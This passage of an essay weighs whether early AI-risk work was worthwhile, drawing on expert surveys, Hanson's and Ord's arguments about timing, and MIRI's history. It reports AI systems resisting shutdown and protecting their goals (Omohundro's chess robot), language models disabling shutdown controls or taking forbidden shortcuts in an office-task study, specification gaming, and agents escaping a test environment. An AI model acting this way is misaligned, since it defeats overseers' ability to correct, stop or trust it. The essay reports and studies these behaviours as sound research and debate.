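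It is less clear how seriously to take the numbers. Grace and colleagues warned that their respondents were experts in AI research, not in forecasting. In the 2022 tournament described earlier, superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI specialists put it at 3%. But the superforecasters were further off than the specialists about AI's progress in mathematics, and neither group had ever been able to check a forecast of extinction against the outcome and learn from it.

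Some researchers objected to the questions themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought its questions presupposed the risk. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) made a similar criticism in *What are AI researchers worried about?* In the summer of 2024 they surveyed 4,260 researchers and asked them to name, in their own words, the one thing that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. When asked to weigh benefits against risks, 87% said the benefits were greater or the two were balanced.

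O'Donovan's team saw this as a correction to the focus on long-term dangers. It shows that extinction is not most researchers' main worry, but it does not contradict Grace's figures. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe decades from now may still worry most about fraud this year, and may expect the benefits to outweigh the risks on average.

Both surveys are also getting old. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions another round of Grace's survey in 2024, but its results had not appeared by October 2025. No survey of this size has measured researchers' views of the danger since the mathematical results and security incidents of 2026.

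For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people, mostly academic researchers in machine learning. They fell roughly into two camps, one that saw future AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent people might fail to control. Karnofsky thought in 2012 that this distinction might explain the experts' silence, but then dropped the idea because no researcher seemed to use it. Field's results suggest that many researchers did think in those terms, whether or not they argued that way in print.

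In Field's survey, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about", while 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The two shares add up to 119%, so at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. Some of them may have been thinking of catastrophes not involving AGI, or thought that only specialists needed to worry.

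Many of the experts had never studied AI risk. Field found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. This is the idea that machines with very different goals would all tend to seek things such as self-preservation, because these help with almost any goal, and it is one of the main arguments for expecting a capable machine to resist control. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that people could always just switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

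Field suggested that much of the scepticism came from unfamiliarity with the research, but his evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Causation may also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it. About one in ten of the people he invited replied, and he had recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship on AI safety.

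He also ran a small experiment in which he randomly assigned people to read a short passage, either one of three warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, or a news article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Their opinions hardly changed, whichever passage they read. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but if people were unworried only because they had never encountered the arguments, reading one should have changed their opinions more.

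## Whether anything useful could have been done in 2008

Someone in 2008 could have expected AI within decades, dismissed the experts' lack of concern and still seen no point in working on the danger, because they believed nobody could yet do anything useful about it. This was part of what Andrew Ng later meant by his remark about Mars. AI arriving early would not prove that belief wrong. The AAAI panel did not fully share this view, since it supported research on verifying how software behaves.

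### Hanson's case for waiting

The most careful argument for waiting is in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019. Hanson agreed that AI would eventually be a large part of the world and deserve a lot of attention, and objected only to the timing. He argued that people would know more later, including what the systems looked like and how businesses used them, and that anyone who saved their money and effort until then would have more to use.

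Hanson thought that useful work on future problems nearly always starts from a concrete design. Engineers planning a nuclear plant ask what would happen if a particular pipe burst or strut broke, then consider pairs of failures, and change the plans accordingly. They could not do this with an abstract description of a power source. Hanson imagined asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. He said it would have been crazy for them to build up a field of experts, because a field is worth building only shortly before people need it.

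Most problems also appear on a small scale first. Each car crash kills few people, so engineers could wait for crashes and learn from them. Hanson expected problems with AI to appear in a similar way, and he doubted that people had to settle anything big in advance. He also feared that early alarm would backfire. The public has learned to ignore enthusiasts who have said for fifty years that it is time to colonize space.

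Hanson acknowledged one main exception, the case in which AI appeared suddenly, fully formed and beyond anyone's influence. People could then act only beforehand, and because they would not know the date, they would have to start at once. Even with an average wait of two centuries, the chance of arrival would be about 0.5% every year, which he agreed was high enough to justify doing something. But like Aaronson, he expected AI to need many small advances, which made an early surprise unlikely.

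So his case did depend on when human-level AI would arrive. He still thought it was at least a century away, and told AI Impacts, "It's just not soon," the year before OpenAI published GPT-3. When his interviewers described safety research on neural networks, he had no objection to it on the assumption that such systems would reach human level within twenty years, but he thought that assumption improbable.

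He also did not want everyone to stop. He said that somebody always has to be asking whether it is time to start, that ten people might be enough and a hundred probably would be, and that it might be worth setting up a system to track progress. By that standard, the handful of people working on AI risk in 2008 were not too many.

### Work that takes time

People who warned early about AI risk had already conceded part of Hanson's argument. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that as advanced AI got closer, it would become easier to learn how to reduce the risks. They therefore recommended work "whose benefits will compound over time", such as theoretical research, better forecasting methods and ways to prevent an arms race.

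In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord weighed the reasons for working early or late. The main reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness, was that someone who spent ten years making self-improving AI safer might discover that another risk mattered more, that regulation would have done more good, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

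Saving also strengthens the case for delay. Money that earns 3% a year after inflation doubles in about 24 years. If an hour of research is ten times as valuable by then, the saved money does twenty times as much good.

But some work is more useful the earlier people do it. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, an early correction prevents more wasted effort. Training is useful for the rest of a career. Recruits bring in further recruits, so Ord thought an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later. He advised people to leave most specific research for later decades and first build up money, influence and supporters, which they could use on whichever problem turned out to matter. He assumed human-level AI was decades away because Müller and Bostrom's survey suggested it would arrive in 2040 or 2050.

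Ord also considered research that people can only do in sequence, as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Hiring more people at the end does little to speed it up. Suppose making AI safe takes 15 years of successive steps. The table shows how much of the work is done when AI arrives, depending on when people start.

| AI arrives after | Start at once | Start after 5 years | Start after 10 years | Longest wait that costs nothing |
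|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 of 15 years | 5 of 15 years | nothing | none |
| 20 years | all, with 5 years to spare | all, just in time | 10 of 15 years | 5 years |
| 50 years | all, with 35 years to spare | all, with 30 to spare | all, with 25 to spare | 35 years |

If AI is 50 years away, Hanson is right and people can safely wait for decades. If it is 10 years away, they can finish only two-thirds of the work, even if they start immediately.

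People do not know which row they are in, but suppose they consider all three equally likely. If they start at once, they have a two in three chance of finishing, and if they wait ten years, the chance falls to one in three. Waiting is then worthwhile only if it more than doubles the chance that they are working on the right kind of system. If that chance is 20% now and would be 50% in ten years, starting at once gives a 13% chance of success and waiting gives 17%. If it is 30% now, starting at once gives 20%, which is better than waiting. If the difference is tenfold, as Ord guessed, waiting is much better. But a few people can start while others save, which is roughly what Hanson proposed.

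Recruiting and training the researchers also takes time. If that takes ten years and their research takes another 15, the whole job takes 25 years. Even an immediate start would then be too late if AI arrives in 20.

A tracking system solves the problem if it gives at least 15 years' warning. Hanson was looking for signs in 2019 and was confident AI was not close. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will be able to replace the best AI researchers in 2027, he had about eight years left. Someone who waited for ChatGPT, in late 2022, had about five, and someone who began in 2008 had nineteen. Small failures came first, as Hanson expected, but if that forecast is right, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment only about a year before the milestone.

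The forecast may prove too early, and nobody has shown that the work needs 15 years. Ord was less certain about sequential work than about anything else in his essay, because examples from business suggested a lead of only a couple of years.

### Omohundro's subgoals

The best test of whether anyone could do useful work in 2008 is whether people still use any of it, and one idea from that year clearly passes. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro presented it in March 2008 in a ten-minute talk at the first AGI conference, in Memphis, and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). His example was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess.

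1. If somebody switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so it will act to prevent that.
2. If somebody changes its goal, it will play less chess in future, so it will protect the goal.
3. With more computing power, energy and materials it can play better, so it will try to acquire them, and nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts.

None of these steps depends on the goal being chess. Omohundro said he did not care what the goal was, or whether engineers built the system from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. The argument applies to any system that chooses actions for their effect on a goal, so it does not require the concrete design that Hanson thought people needed before they could say anything useful about failures.

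Other parts of the talk did assume a design. Omohundro expected powerful systems to rewrite their own software and to make their goals explicit as a utility function, a formula that scores how desirable each outcome is. He reasoned that inconsistent preferences waste resources, so a system that examines itself would remove them. For example, a system that would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis will drive in circles forever. Today's language models have no such formula written in their parameters, and so far their developers make most of the improvements to them.

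Omohundro was describing instrumental convergence, which most of Field's respondents knew only by name or not at all. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) names Omohundro and Nick Bostrom as the idea's most prominent advocates, and *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a paper about a recent reasoning model, still cites Omohundro's 2008 paper.

Researchers can also test it now. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven realistic office tasks. In one, the model had to save a training run before a cost-control system shut it down. It could export the results and ask for an extension, or take a shortcut and disable the shutdown controls. Each task had eight versions, most of which forbade the shortcut, and each model tried every version three times, for a total of 1,680 attempts.

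The models took a shortcut in 86 attempts, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these. Blocking the permitted route, so that only the shortcut would work, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. So the models' behaviour depended partly on whether they needed the shortcut, as Omohundro's reasoning suggests. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did not conclude that the models were planning against people, and some of the shortcuts were ordinary rule-breaking rather than self-protection. A rate of 5% is also far below Omohundro's "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system", though he was describing more powerful systems.

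The most thorough recent criticism is *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), by the philosopher David Thorstad. It distinguishes the claim that power would help a machine achieve many different goals from the claims that many machines will therefore seek power, and that they will seek so much of it that humanity permanently loses control. The case for catastrophe needs the third claim, but Thorstad argues that the usual defences of instrumental convergence establish much less. He gives the example that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

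This is a good objection to the example of the chess robot, which has only one goal. It is weaker if developers cannot reliably give a machine the other values that would restrain it. Thorstad thinks language models understand morality well enough to make disastrous goals unlikely. When he told GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. But a model's answer is limited evidence of what it will do, and the models in the office tasks sometimes took shortcuts that written rules forbade.

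### The alignment problem and the people it attracted

The people who warned early about AI risk also gave the field its central problem: how to make a machine pursue the goals that people intend. Yudkowsky's smiling faces were an invented example, but researchers have since seen the same kind of failure in trained systems. Thorstad, though a sceptic, lists several. One program was rewarded for leaving few dry tomato plants in view, and it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad says that these systems were very simple, and that no known case comes close to the failure a catastrophe would require.

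Yudkowsky and colleagues anticipated part of the remedy in 2010, when they suggested that an AI might learn human values by watching people and asking them questions, because those values were too complicated for programmers to write down. Developers now train language models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers. The resemblance alone doesn't prove that the early work led to this method, but Paul Christiano, who helped develop it as a way to align AI, had been active since 2010 on LessWrong, the community blog that grew out of Yudkowsky's writings.

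The effort attracted other people who became important. In *What just happened?* (2026), a history of the field, Richard Ngo names Shane Legg as an early LessWrong commenter. Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks the community's greatest strength was its habit of taking simple ideas seriously and building on them. He doesn't consider Omohundro's argument deep or surprising, but says no other community was reliably producing such analyses.

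Outsiders are less impressed. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that AI safety has no standard argument for critics to answer. They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the dispute. But Hanson raised a similar doubt in 2019, when he asked how many of the people who thought AI risk was serious thought so for the same reasons.

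### Research on systems nobody built

Much of the early technical work fits Hanson's objection. The first research programme on the institute's 2010 list was about programs that rewrite themselves while keeping their goals fixed. Its model was the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Nobody has built a powerful AI this way, and developers cannot read a language model's goals from its parameters, let alone prove that the goals will stay the same. The second programme was about safe emulations of human brains, which nobody has built either. Hanson had also expected progress to come through emulation, so his forecast was no better.

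The institute continued in this direction after it became MIRI. MIRI describes its research from 2013 to 2018 as work on foundational mathematical problems. An early contributor to agent foundations, as this field is known, wrote in the comments on Ngo's history that the field had little connection to the AI that companies are now developing. He called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and left others to decide whether the work deserved funding.

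Another commenter, Wei Dai, had the more serious complaint that for years MIRI had planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI itself, with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. Someone replied that the plan at least "failed gracefully", because its first step was to understand intelligence, and MIRI never got past that step. Ngo now works on agent foundations and hopes the theory will help people align neural networks. He admits this gives him an interest in defending it.

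Some researchers who study actual language models are more optimistic than the field was in the 2010s. In January 2026, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. If he is right, Hanson's advice looks good, because nobody could have studied these models in 2008.

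Transformer and *How hard a problem is alignment?*, an essay from early 2026, both dispute that the problem is nearly solved. The essay guesses that 10 to 20% of the work is done, though like Hanson's fractions, this guess isn't based on a defined scale. Its author sees little chance of finishing in time and wants the field to grow more than twice as fast. A field that is short of people would have benefited from an earlier start, even if its first members worked on the wrong designs.

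### Whether the early effort did harm

Some people who take the danger seriously now think the early effort made it worse. Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get its first funding. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes how he inspired one of the company's founders and connected it with the investor Peter Thiel. Jaan Tallinn, who feared that a race to build AGI might cause human extinction, was another early investor in DeepMind. Salon (2024) argued that his money had helped start that race.

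OpenAI was partly a response to the same fears. Before its launch in 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly build AI anyway, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Big Think quotes Yudkowsky as saying he realized at the launch that humanity "probably wasn't going to survive this". Open Philanthropy, which had come to accept the warnings, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 in return for a board seat. Ngo calculates that this was over 20% of all charitable donations OpenAI ever received. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million the same year.

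In a second essay, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), Ngo argues that alignment researchers then sped up AI directly. Dario Amodei led the scaling up of GPT-3 at OpenAI, partly on the grounds that safety researchers needed more capable models to study. Christiano and others developed training from human feedback. OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from a 175-billion-parameter model trained without it. The method was meant to make models behave as people wanted, but it also made them much better products, and OpenAI used it in ChatGPT.

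Christiano disputes how much this mattered. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, makes much the same accusation as Ngo but grants that all this might have happened anyway. That seems likely in the long run, since people with no particular worry about AI risk produced the graphics chips, the web text, the ImageNet photographs and the transformer. The people who warned early about AI may have brought large language models forward by some years, though nobody can say how many. Ngo is not confident that the faster progress was bad for the world, but he objects that a community whose stated plan was to advance safety faster than capabilities mostly did the reverse.

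His critics include people from the same community. One commenter wrote that Amodei and Christiano's view had predicted events better than anyone else's. Another wrote that many readers think it is good for the world that Anthropic exists.

If Ngo is even partly right, the claim that nobody could do anything in 2008 was wrong, because a small group with little money had an unexpected influence on who founded the leading companies and what they believed. Ord had said that early choices of direction matter more than later ones, and that is equally true of bad choices. Aaronson made a stronger objection in 2008, when he doubted that anyone could know whether preparations would do more good than harm.

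### Right for the wrong reasons

Many of the people who warned early about AI risk misjudged how AI would arrive. Yudkowsky expected someone to find a missing insight. Legg's guess about neural networks was much closer. By 2018 Christiano was arguing that people might build AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and that the change would be more gradual than Yudkowsky thought. *Pragmatism and Pessimization* judges that events have supported Christiano on both points.

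Gradual progress weakens one of the main reasons the early warners gave for urgency. Hanson noticed in 2019 that people were abandoning the idea of a sudden explosion without offering another reason to start early. One such reason is that preparation may take longer than the warning people get. In the table above, waiting ten years is harmful if AI arrives after twenty, whether it arrives suddenly or gradually.

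The other main arguments for early concern did not depend on what kind of machine people eventually built. One was that not knowing when capable AI would arrive was no reason to assume it was far off. Another was that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. The people who made these arguments were not right by luck, although the early arrival of capable systems does not prove that such systems will escape control.

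The mistake about the route harmed their research more. MIRI (2025) wrote in a fundraising appeal that its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 was technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. It has since turned to warning the public about the race to build such AI.
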